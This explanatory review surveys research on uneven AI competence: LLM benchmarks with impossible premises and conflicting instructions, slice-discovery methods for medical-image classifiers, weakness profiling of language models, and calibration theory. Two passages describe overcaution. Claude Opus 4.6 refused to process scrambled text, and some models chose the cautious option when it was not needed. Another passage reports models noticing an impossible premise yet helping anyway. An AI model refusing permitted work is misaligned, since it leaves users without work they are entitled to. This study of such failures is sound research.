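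Conflicting instructions and impossible premises probably stood out because a model can pass most of the other tests by finding and doing the original calculation. The models may have handled missing numbers so well because the calculation can't be completed without them. An impossible premise leaves all the numbers in place, so a model can complete the calculation and give a wrong answer. With conflicting instructions, the model has to reject a command to reach the original answer. Failure there may depend on which instructions the developer trained the model to put first, so it doesn't necessarily show a weakness in maths.

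Golsefid's prompt told the tested models not to invent an answer if the scenario was impossible, so they had permission to object. But language models, not people, judged whether the questions were unanswerable. If a made-up problem says that a hen lays 40 eggs an hour and asks how many it lays in three hours, many people would answer 120. The tested models also got no answerable questions under that prompt, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Phi-4-mini, the worst at maths, did best on the unanswerable questions, perhaps because it declined more readily.

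### What newer models still get wrong

Other researchers have tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, but none of these tests repeated the conflicting instructions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so even these results may be out of date.

The best models now cope with most changes to how a problem is written. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from a US school mathematics competition in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to undo each change. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% and 53% for two models that anyone can download. Some failures may not be reasoning errors, because the researchers marked any response that reached a length limit as wrong.

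Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had a clear boundary within this task. On the 2024 problems, it scored 99% when the text snaked across the page in rows but 65% when it ran up and down in columns. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52% on average, mostly because it refused to process scrambled text, which the researchers suspect its safety filters misclassified as an attack. These refusals are a nuisance, but users can at least see that the model hasn't done the task.

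Models still often failed when a request had an impossible premise. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that contain an impossible step, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it identified the problem and declined in only 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. In another 21.7%, GPT-5.5 pointed out the problem and then helped anyway. The researchers had kept requests that made a test model fail, so these rates are weak evidence of how models perform in everyday use.

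Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it. They took responses in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked each model about the physical fact on its own. Each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence for those cases, but it doesn't show what the models knew when they never mentioned the problem.

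False assumptions in real questions can be subtle. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rested on a false assumption. When asked directly whether each question was sound, Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and faulty ones 0.84.

An undated test published by Arena, which ranks AI models, suggests that training makes a large difference. The test contains 100 nonsensical questions written in real technical language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of them, GPT-5.4 to 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges.

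A model that objected to every request would get a perfect score on both Arena's test and Wu and colleagues' test. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a test that would detect such a model. They began with a question that had spread on social media in February 2026, asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. A model that answers "drive" may just favour driving, so the test also needs a question to which the right answer is "walk", such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

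Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of this kind, with a hidden condition that applies in one version and not in the other. In one pair, they only changed "couch" to "lamp". They measured the difference between two probabilities:

Selectivity = P(cautious option | condition applies) − P(cautious option | condition removed)

A model that always picks the cautious option scores 0. The table shows four of the ten models and the people who checked the questions.

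| | Cautious option when needed | Cautious option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first of the ten on the first column alone, but it ranks fourth on selectivity. The human result is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed.

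The ten models remained weaker on one subtype, in which something had to be physically present at the destination, like the car at the car wash. They chose correctly 73% of the time on these problems, compared with 92–100% for the other kinds of condition. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on them and 92% overall. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they had found the same weakness in an earlier test of 14 models.

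### Other explanations for a drop

A model may fail because of the prompt around a question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside three different prompts, 20 times each. With a short prompt containing only a structured method of reasoning, the model gave the correct answer, driving, all 20 times. The other two prompts placed the same method within a longer set of instructions, and the model recommended driving 0 and 6 times. A weakness can therefore depend on the combination of model and prompt. It is still a boundary for people using a product with a fixed prompt, but a test of the model alone might miss it.

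A prompt can also seem to improve a model's judgment when it only makes the model more cautious. Wu and colleagues found that adding an instruction to first check whether a task was feasible greatly improved results on their impossible requests. They didn't include matching possible requests, so the model may simply have objected more often. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models and scored both halves of each pair. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions had seemed to help in their earlier test, but on the paired questions it made the model choose the cautious option more often when caution was unnecessary.

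A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a difference in accuracy between two variants may be due to chance. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists an olympiad problem on which Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% to 30% when typing errors were added. If those figures come from ten attempts each, as the round numbers suggest, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The problem is also one of several examples chosen to illustrate large drops. Li and colleagues reduced the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference by asking every question seven times and calculating a margin of error across the 100 scenarios.

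Some test questions are faulty. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found that a public collection of false-premise questions included "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" twice, once as answerable and once as unanswerable, so no model could get both right. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports a maths problem on which three methods failed in the same way, and suggests having people check whether the wording of such problems is ambiguous. Li and colleagues had five people judge each version of their 141 candidate scenarios and kept 100.

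The marking can also be wrong. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge and told it about the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where the condition no longer applied. When the judge saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

The weakness on things that must be physically present is the best supported of those described here. It appeared over repeated attempts at human-checked questions, with a control for overcaution. The evidence on impossible premises covers more models and more kinds of question but lacks that control, so the size of that weakness is uncertain.

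### A search for causes in an artificial task

These tests show where models fail but not why, because nobody knows every intermediate step a large model carries out. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) looked for causes in a task simple enough that every step can be worked out exactly. The title adapts the term "jagged intelligence", which the economist Joshua Gans credits to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

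In this task, a network sees a series of boards, each with four weights distributed among five slots. The task has two layers. The lower layer is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the first slot's total, measured in twelfths. A total of 12 or less makes the board "low", 24 or more makes it "high", and anything between is "neutral". A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged.

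When the switch is off, the probabilities that the next board is low, neutral or high are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When it is on, they are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The network has to predict these probabilities, so it needs both the first slot's total and some memory of earlier boards. Tsiokos trained small networks on the predictions alone, without giving them the totals.

To measure what a network had learned about the totals, Tsiokos used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from the network's internal numbers. On boards the probe had not been trained on, its accuracy for the first slot's total was 97–98%, up from 26–37% before the network's training. For the other four slots, which are not needed for the predictions, accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more powerful probe still got about 38% for those slots, so the information had become harder to read but had not disappeared.

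The networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that ignores earlier boards. But on some specially constructed sequences, the error reached about 0.25 in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. The correct probabilities with the switch on and with it off are exactly 0.25 apart by this measure, so the network's predictions were as far off as if they were for the wrong switch position.

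Tsiokos then tested a later set of networks on all 24,435 possible boards. In three runs, the networks got the category wrong on 58, 328 and 87 boards. Of these 473 errors, 433 were on boards with first-slot totals next to the cutoffs (11–13 or 23–25), although only 4% of all boards are in those ranges.

Tsiokos examined 162 selected sequences and found 42 with errors above the permitted limit. Twenty of these failures coincided with a misread of the current board, so misreads explain at most about half of them. Three others seemed to come from the network's memory, and 19 had no identified cause.

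Experiments that changed one thing at a time give stronger evidence about causes. Some networks had learned to output the totals along with the prediction, but the part that made the prediction did not receive the totals. These networks misread 331, 725 and 637 boards in three runs. Connecting the two parts cut this to 117, 43 and 39. The format of the totals also mattered. Networks given the exact totals misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when each possible value had its own input, but 317, 121 and 10 when the totals were given as ordinary numbers.

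Further training could also destroy a skill. Tsiokos took a network that added up the weights correctly in all 1,555 test cases and trained it on the predictions alone. After a single update, its totals were right in only 393, 5 and 518 cases in the three runs. All 1,555 stayed correct when the prediction training was blocked from changing the part of the network that did the adding. Even perfect totals did not ensure reliable predictions, however. In the last set of experiments, only one of the three runs with perfect totals met every accuracy requirement.

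An experiment like this can show that a cause is possible, but not how common it is in large models. These networks had about 40,000 adjustable numbers, and Tsiokos ran each condition only three times on one family of tasks. Still, one clear example proves that a network can contain a quantity without using it properly. Wu and colleagues' models showed a similar gap when they gave the right physical fact on request after failing to act on it, though the cause may be different. Researchers could test this by choosing a task with known intermediate steps, giving a large model the correct result of one step, and checking whether its errors on the weak subtype go away.

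## Algorithms that search for failing subtypes

A *slice discovery method* is an algorithm that searches a model's results for groups of similar cases with many errors. A person then works out what the cases in a group have in common. Unlike most tests of language models, the method doesn't require someone to start with an idea of what might go wrong, such as an impossible premise or a long background. The clustering in the 2019 audit of X-ray detectors was an early, simple version of this method.

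### From embeddings to descriptions

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) summarises nine such methods, most of which follow the same pattern. A neural network turns each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. Many methods then shorten the lists, because groups are usually easier to find among shorter lists. A clustering algorithm sorts the cases into groups, and the method ranks the groups by error rate or a related measure. Some methods also describe each group in words.

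In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced the first method that could write such descriptions, and later researchers have often adapted it or compared their own methods with it. Domino gets its embeddings from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures. One network embeds pictures and the other embeds text, and training makes a picture's embedding similar to its caption's. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, the researchers used similar pairs of networks trained on medical text. Domino then shortens each embedding to 128 numbers.

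The clustering step uses a *mixture model*. It assumes that every case belongs to one of a fixed number of slices. Each slice has a typical embedding with some spread around it, its own mix of correct answers, and its own mix of answers from the classifier. A case fits slice j to this degree:

fit_j = share_j × P(embedding | j) × P(correct answer | j)^γ × P(classifier's answer | j)^γ

Here share_j is the fraction of cases in slice j. The algorithm starts with a rough set of slices. It then calculates how well each case fits each slice, recalculates the slices from the cases that fit them, and repeats these two steps until the overall fit stops improving.

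The exponent γ controls how much weight the algorithm gives to errors. At γ = 0, it groups cases by appearance alone. As a made-up example, suppose two slices of the same size contain only pneumothorax cases, and the detector misses 90% of the cases in one and 30% in the other. If a missed case looks equally typical of both slices, it fits the first three times as well as the second at γ = 1, and nine times as well at γ = 2. A high γ therefore groups errors of the same kind, but if it is too high, the cases in a slice may have little else in common.

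To describe a slice, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the most common class in the slice. For a slice of missed pneumothoraces, this removes what all pneumothorax X-rays share and leaves what is unusual about the missed ones. Because text and image embeddings are comparable, Domino can then search a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the remainder.

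The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a classifier and a known weak subtype. They had created each weakness by making the subtype rare, giving it bad labels, or tying the right answer to a misleading cue. Domino found 36% of the weak subtypes, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On photographs, the first phrase it chose was the subtype's name or a synonym in 35–41% of tests, depending on the cause of the weakness. The main measure counted how many of the top ten cases in a slice belonged to the weak subtype, so a method could score well without finding the rest of the subtype.

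Sorting the cases by correct answer and classifier's answer is much simpler than using Domino's mixture model, but it worked better on photographs when the weakness came from a misleading cue. For example, if a bird detector relies on the sky, most of its false alarms will be pictures of sky, so grouping the false alarms together already reveals what they have in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that tools like Domino can miss important weaknesses and so could give developers a false sense of security.

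### Planted blind spots

Nobody knows all the weaknesses of a classifier trained on real photographs, which makes false discoveries hard to count. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem with SpotCheck, a test that uses simple computer-drawn images. The classifier has to recognise whether an image contains a square, while other features vary, such as the background, the presence of a circle, and the size, colour and texture of the objects.

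The researchers chose combinations of five to seven features as blind spots and gave every training image with one of those combinations the wrong label. The resulting classifiers correctly labeled about 99% of images outside the blind spots and almost none inside them. They built 100 such classifiers, each with one to three blind spots. To decide whether a method had found a blind spot, they took the slices in which at least 80% of the images belonged to it and checked whether those slices together covered at least 80% of the blind spot.

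They also introduced their own method, PlaneSpot. It reduces each of the classifier's embeddings to two numbers, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and clusters the results with a mixture model. It ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, so a tiny cluster with two or three errors doesn't come first.

| Method | Source of embeddings | Blind spots found, drawn images | False discoveries, drawn images | Blind spots found, photographs |
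|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | The classifier itself | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | The classifier itself | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | A separate, more robust classifier | 43% | 3% | 9% |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, even though the researchers had lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50% for those tests. The methods generally did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, and they often merged two or more into one slice. Most also had trouble with narrowly defined blind spots. On photographs, Domino beat PlaneSpot when the classifier had one broad blind spot, but PlaneSpot did better when there were several. A developer who doesn't yet know a classifier's blind spots can't use this result to choose between the two methods.

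Even the results on drawn images probably overstate how well the methods work. The researchers tuned each method's settings on 20 classifiers whose blind spots they knew, which a developer can't do with a new model. The classifiers also failed almost completely inside their blind spots, whereas a real detector that finds 80% of one subtype and 95% of the rest would have a much fainter pattern of errors.

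### What people conclude from a slice

People can misread the slices that these algorithms find. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises 90% of zebras in pictures with people. Because slice discovery methods look for errors, such a method could return only the missed 10%, and a person looking at those pictures might conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

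Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people reach wrong conclusions of this kind. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, without planting any errors, and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its results for five objects, including giraffes and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 pictures, without knowing where each set came from. Four sets came from Domino, four from PlaneSpot, and four were random selections of the network's errors. For each set, the students described a group of pictures on which they thought the network did badly.

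The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each description, such as "broccoli on pizza", and measured the network's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general.

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions | Pictures that matched the description (average out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
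| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Significantly more pictures matched the description for both Domino and PlaneSpot than for random errors. In the share of correct descriptions, the only statistically significant difference was between Domino and random errors. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blind spots than Domino, so success on that kind of test may not predict how useful a method is to people.

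Slices whose pictures mostly fit one description were no more trustworthy than the rest. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a slice from Domino or PlaneSpot were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' slices. The three students who looked at each slice also often disagreed about what they saw. They all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of these slices and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

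The study provides little evidence about rare subtypes, because the researchers required at least 15 matching photographs to check a description, and only 136 of the 180 descriptions had that many. Its results still show that a description of a slice is a guess, and a developer should test it on other cases that fit the description before acting on it.

### Searches in medical images

Earlier research had found that pneumothorax detectors performed differently for men and women, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. Olesen and colleagues clustered a detector's embeddings and ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the detector's confidence and the true answer (1 or 0). The results suggested that chest drains might explain the difference. The detector was more confident when a drain was visible, and in one dataset 23.0% of men without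 a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. To test this explanation, the researchers gave both sexes the same share of drains in the test set, and the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

They already knew about the drains from earlier work, but a second search turned up something new. In a network that detects atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung), the best and worst slices seemed to differ in how many X-rays showed the cables of a heart monitor. The researchers labelled 100 images from each slice to check:

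| X-rays showing cables | Worst slice | Best slice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Patients without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

The network apparently used the cables as a sign of the disease. This is better evidence for slice discovery than the clustering in the 2019 audit, where the researchers knew what they were looking for. However, they didn't repeat the balancing experiment for the cables, so the cause is less certain than for the drains.

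The original Domino needs the correct answer to assign a case to a slice, so it can't place new patients whose diagnosis is still unknown. In 2025, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues presented a simplified version that forms groups using only image embeddings and the classifier's predictions (*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*). They first tested it by adding two artificial marks to chest X-rays so that the marks correlated with the disease label. The method recovered the differences in accuracy that the marks caused, without information about which images had them.

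They then divided unaltered images into 15 groups. On chest X-rays, accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in the worst. Groups defined by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other diseases, revealed no failures that severe. The method may explain part of this difference, because the gap between the best and worst of 15 groups tends to be larger than the gap between two groups, such as men and women, even if chance causes all the variation.

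The most extreme result came from photographs of skin lesions. In one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, the classifier was right about only 5%, so it must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. The clustering gave the classifier's predictions a lot of weight (γ = 50), so it may have grouped these images partly because they were false alarms. The groups did match lesion colour and size well, which suggests that the images also shared some visible features.

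Hospitals can also lack the records needed to compare ordinary groups. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, propose estimating the missing attributes from the image. Their system, CAPRA, assigns each image probabilities for attributes such as age group, sex and image quality, then corrects them using a small set of images that have records. On eye photographs, having records for 2–5% of the images provided most of the benefit.

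CAPRA's groups matched the true groups for 83% of eye photographs, compared with 38% for clusters that used only the images. On chest X-rays, the figures were 71% and 72%, so CAPRA had no advantage. Its estimates of how much performance varied between groups were also poor:

| Performance gap between groups (percentage points) | True records | CAPRA |
|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 4.9 | 19.0 |
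| Skin photographs | 33.4 | 10.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 6.3 | 22.5 |

A hospital that relied on CAPRA would have greatly overestimated two of these gaps and missed most of the third, which was the largest. CAPRA also covers only attributes that somebody has listed in advance, so it would not have found the heart monitor cables unless its developers had already thought of them.

### Features that a network may discard

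PlaneSpot and the method from Olesen and colleagues both cluster the embeddings of the classifier they examine. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* argues that these embeddings may leave out the irregularities that cause some of the classifier's errors, because training pushes a network to ignore differences that shouldn't affect its answer, such as scanner noise. Clustering the embeddings would then fail to group those errors together.

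The objection isn't quite right, because any feature that changes the network's answer must leave some trace in the network. But that trace might be impossible to recognise. If noise hides the signs of disease, the embedding may look much like that of any other missed case, with nothing to show that noise was the cause.

The evidence is mixed on whether these algorithms should use the classifier's own embeddings or those of an outside network. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, searches were nearly 15 percentage points more precise with outside embeddings than with the classifier's own. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading cue, probably because its embeddings then had to represent the cue. But PlaneSpot, which used the classifier's own embeddings, found the most planted blind spots.

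The spectral study uses Fourier transforms instead of embeddings. A Fourier transform separates an image into waves, from gradual changes in brightness across the whole picture to fine detail such as edges and noise. The researchers averaged the strength of the waves at each scale to get a curve for every X-ray, then clustered X-rays with similarly shaped curves. They trained detectors for three conditions on X-rays from one source and tested them on X-rays from three other sources.

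Performance varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same sizes and with the same proportions of sick patients, sometimes nearly twice as much. This control makes the result more convincing than a large gap alone. In one collection, the AUC for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 0.645 in the worst cluster, but between 0.82 and 0.86 in every group when the researchers divided the same X-rays by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray beam.

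However, that worst slice appears to be an "outlier" group, into which the researchers pooled all clusters with fewer than ten images. The group's AUC in this collection was 0.190 below the overall figure of 0.835, which gives exactly 0.645. Its X-rays may be unusual in different ways, so a doctor might not recognise the group as a subtype. Across the nine combinations of condition and collection, performance on the outliers was worse than average in seven and better in two. The study compared its method with two out-of-distribution detectors but not with Domino or PlaneSpot, so it did not directly test its objection to embeddings.

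### Weakness profiles of language models

Earlier tools used the meaning of text to build profiles of a model's weaknesses. EvalTree, for example, clusters questions by their embeddings. Two methods from 2026 instead give many language models the same questions and rely mainly on which models get which questions wrong.

For *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) collected results from 18 models on 2,664 tasks in maths, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed. FailureScope represents each task mainly by which models passed or failed it, and slightly by the meaning of its text. Clustering the tasks this way produced 25 groups. Twelve of the models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, so Saban filled the gaps with each model's average.

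To test the groups, he left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and tried to rank the missing model's weaknesses using only a few tasks. He measured success with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, tau was 0.81, so about 90% of pairs were in the right order. Tau was 0.34 for 50 random tasks and 0.64 for 50 tasks spread evenly across the benchmarks. With 100 tasks, spreading them across the benchmarks worked slightly better than using FailureScope's groups, so the groups had an advantage only in very short tests.

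Much of what the method predicts is difficulty shared across models. A majority vote of the other models predicted which groups the left-out model would fail with an AUC of 0.74, without using any information about that model. Using the most similar model instead raised the AUC to 0.88. Saban does not claim that the groups would work for models much stronger than the ones he used.

The data are also suspect. According to Saban's counts, all four recent models failed 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPT-5.4, one of the four, therefore got at most 29% of them right. But *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 88.7% on MMLU. All four models also supposedly failed 453 of 500 short programming exercises. Together, these two benchmarks account for 809 of the 836 tasks that all four failed. Faulty marking or badly formatted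 prompts are a much more likely explanation than a real inability, and a clustering algorithm cannot distinguish between faults in the test and weaknesses in the model.

TIDE builds a tree that divides a benchmark into smaller and smaller groups of questions. At each step, a language model reads the questions and reference answers, proposes several ways to divide them, and sorts the questions accordingly. It doesn't see how any model performed. TIDE then uses the models' scores to choose among the proposals:

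Gain = α × (V_before − V_after) + (1 − α) × (S_after − S_before)

V is the variance of a model's scores within a group of questions, averaged over the models. S is the variance between the models' average scores. The "after" values are averages over the new groups, weighted by group size. A good division therefore makes each model's scores more consistent within a group, or makes the models' average scores differ more. TIDE also penalises very uneven divisions.

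Chen and colleagues say that this separates model-specific weaknesses from questions that are hard for everybody. They reason that if all models fail a group, there is no variation left in it and the tree stops dividing it. That is true, but the formula can still reward separating that group from the rest in the first place. The invented examples below divide a benchmark into two halves, with α = 0.5:

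| Scores on the two halves | Model A | Model B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite weaknesses | 100%, 60% | 60%, 100% | 0.04 |
| Same mild weakness | 100%, 60% | 100%, 60% | 0.02 |
| Both fail one half completely | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0.125 |

Gain is highest for the division where the two models have exactly the same weakness. A weak group in a TIDE tree may therefore reflect difficulty shared across models, and users have to compare several models on that group to find out.

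The models also scored lower on their weak groups when tested on new questions. Chen and colleagues built each tree from half of the questions and tested it on the other half. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the five models scored 20–33 percentage points lower on their weak groups than on the whole benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the difference was only 1–12 points. In a separate comparison, choosing among the language model's proposals at random instead of by the models' scores cut the average difference from 13.6 points to 1.5, so most of the useful information came from the scores.

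Specific comparisons between models are less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 86.2% and 85.2% on MMLU-Pro, but 81.0% and 61.9% on its questions about anatomical structures. The last two scores would fit 17 and 13 correct answers out of 21. This was the largest gap the researchers found between the two models, and if the group was that small, the gap is only four questions.

### What a deployed model lacks

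All of these methods need cases with known answers to measure accuracy. Bissoto and colleagues' version of Domino can group patients without diagnoses, but it still needs them to measure accuracy within a group. The missing diagnoses may be the ones that matter most, because if a detector finds nothing wrong with an X-ray and the doctor agrees, nobody may order the further test that would show that both were wrong. Most everyday questions to a language model never get a verified answer to compare against.

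A search also needs many cases, with enough from each subtype to confirm a weakness, but a deployed model has to respond to one case at a time. FailureScope needs results from other models on the same tasks, and TIDE needs them to distinguish a model's own weaknesses from difficulties that other models share.

Once a search identifies a weak subtype, a developer could build a detector to flag new cases of it. How well that works depends on whether the detector can recognise the subtype before the diagnosis is known. For example, a program could easily check an X-ray for a chest drain and warn the doctor when there isn't one. But in the dataset that Olesen and colleagues used to compare the sexes, 77% of men and 85% of women without a pneumothorax had no drain either, so the warning would appear on most X-rays of patients without the condition.

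## What theory says about averages, confidence and abstention

The tests and searches described so far find weaknesses in particular systems. Mathematics can show what an average or a confidence score may hide in any system, and which guarantees are possible.

### Gaps between known answers

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats uneven ability as an information problem. Users know roughly how good an AI system is overall, but not how good it is on the case in front of them.

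Gans places all possible cases along a line, with similar cases close together. The correct answer to each case is a number, which varies along the line like a random walk (technically, Brownian motion). The difference between two answers has a variance equal to the distance between the cases, so neighbouring cases usually have similar answers. The system has the correct answer at some points, scattered at random. For any other case, it draws a straight line between the known answers on either side and reads off a value. Its expected squared error is then

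error = (distance to left point × distance to right point) / length of gap

The error is zero at a known point and highest in the middle of a gap, where it is a quarter of the gap's length. It averages a sixth of the length over the whole gap.

A competence boundary lies wherever the error crosses the limit of what a user can tolerate. Suppose that limit is 1. A gap of length 2 is safe throughout because its error never exceeds 0.5. In a gap of length 8, the error reaches 2, and only cases within about 1.2 of either end are safe.

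Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average they experience is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A user who can accept an average of 6 metres would wrongly trust this bridge after hearing that its average span is 5. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It affects any benchmark that gives every region of cases equal weight, however many cases people bring from each. In general,

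experienced average = average gap × (1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. When the points are scattered completely at random, CV is 1 and the experienced average is twice the plain one.

In this model, scaling up an AI system means adding known points. A new point can only shrink the gap it falls into, so no case gets worse. If the number of supports doubles and the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, the average error halves. But people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer spans, and the experienced average is still 1.36 times the plain one. Adding points at random shortens the gaps on average but doesn't make them more equal.

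A developer can even out the gaps by choosing where to add points. On a 10-metre bridge with one span of each length, a new support in the middle of the long span lowers the average error from 1.13 to 0.60, while one in the middle of the short span lowers it only to 1.10. A benchmark that counted each span once would show the same improvement for both, from 0.83 to 0.56, so a developer trying to improve that score would have no reason to start with the worst gap.

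Gans also works out the value of knowing the error in advance. A perfect answer is assumed to be worth 1 more than doing without AI, and an answer at the error limit of 1 is worth nothing extra. By Gans's formulas, someone who used the system for every case on the original bridge would lose 0.13 per case on average. Someone who could see the error and used the system only where it was below the limit would use it for 43% of cases and gain 0.24 per case, averaged over all cases. Since a user who couldn't see the error would do better without the system, knowing the error is worth 0.24 per case.

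Users can also learn from experience which cases to avoid, but if a new version handles those cases well, they may never find out.

Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. Real cases differ in many ways at once. Gans shows that the inspection paradox still holds in more dimensions, but the simple formulas may not. Real training data also covers some subjects much more densely than others, so some regions could stay weak even in a very large system. The gaps in the model fall in random places and need not match any recognisable subtype. New training can also make a real system worse at something, as when a single update destroyed the ability of Tsiokos's networks to add.

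The figure of 6.8 also depends on people bringing cases evenly from the whole line. If they mostly ask about well-covered subjects, they will meet fewer errors than the plain average suggests. Gans's revised version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), instead compares the mix of tasks in a benchmark with the mix in one organisation's work. The organisation loses more to errors than the benchmark implies if and only if the tasks it does most often are those the system handles worst.

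The hypothetical detector that finds 98% of common cases and 40% of rare ones shows how overall sensitivity depends on the mix of cases. Its overall sensitivity is 95.1% if rare cases make up 5% of patients, 97.4% in a hospital where they make up 1%, and 80.6% in one where they make up 30%. Gans wants providers to report results by task category so that organisations can weight them by their own mix of cases.

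### Errors that cancel at one confidence level

If the invented detector always reported 95.1% confidence, its overconfidence on some inputs and underconfidence on others would cancel out. The same can happen within a single confidence level when a model's confidence varies. Suppose a model gives 1,000 of its answers at 90% confidence.

| Subtype (invented figures) | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
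|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 855 | 95% | −5 points |
| Rare | 100 | 45 | 45% | +45 points |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

A larger sample with the same mix would give the same reassuring total.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case among answers to computer security questions. For answers given with confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 answers, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The percentages imply only 87 answers in total, and the researchers chose this case as an illustration, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

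### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called *multicalibration*. They wanted to prevent unfair predictions about people, such as who will repay a loan, but the definition works for any list of groups, including overlapping ones. For every group on the list and every confidence level v, accuracy must be close to v:

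|v − accuracy of the group's answers at confidence v| ≤ α

Here α is a small tolerance. The definition makes an exception for combinations of group and level that contain very few cases.

A developer can reach this standard without retraining the model, by using cases with known answers to correct its confidence scores. An algorithm compares confidence with accuracy for every combination of group and confidence level. If a combination is outside the tolerance, the algorithm moves those scores towards the observed accuracy. That may upset the calibration of an overlapping group, so the algorithm repeats both steps until every combination is within the tolerance.

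Fedorova and colleagues describe a version that always makes the most valuable correction first. Each correction lowers the Brier score, a measure of squared error, by the combination's share of cases times the square of its gap. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

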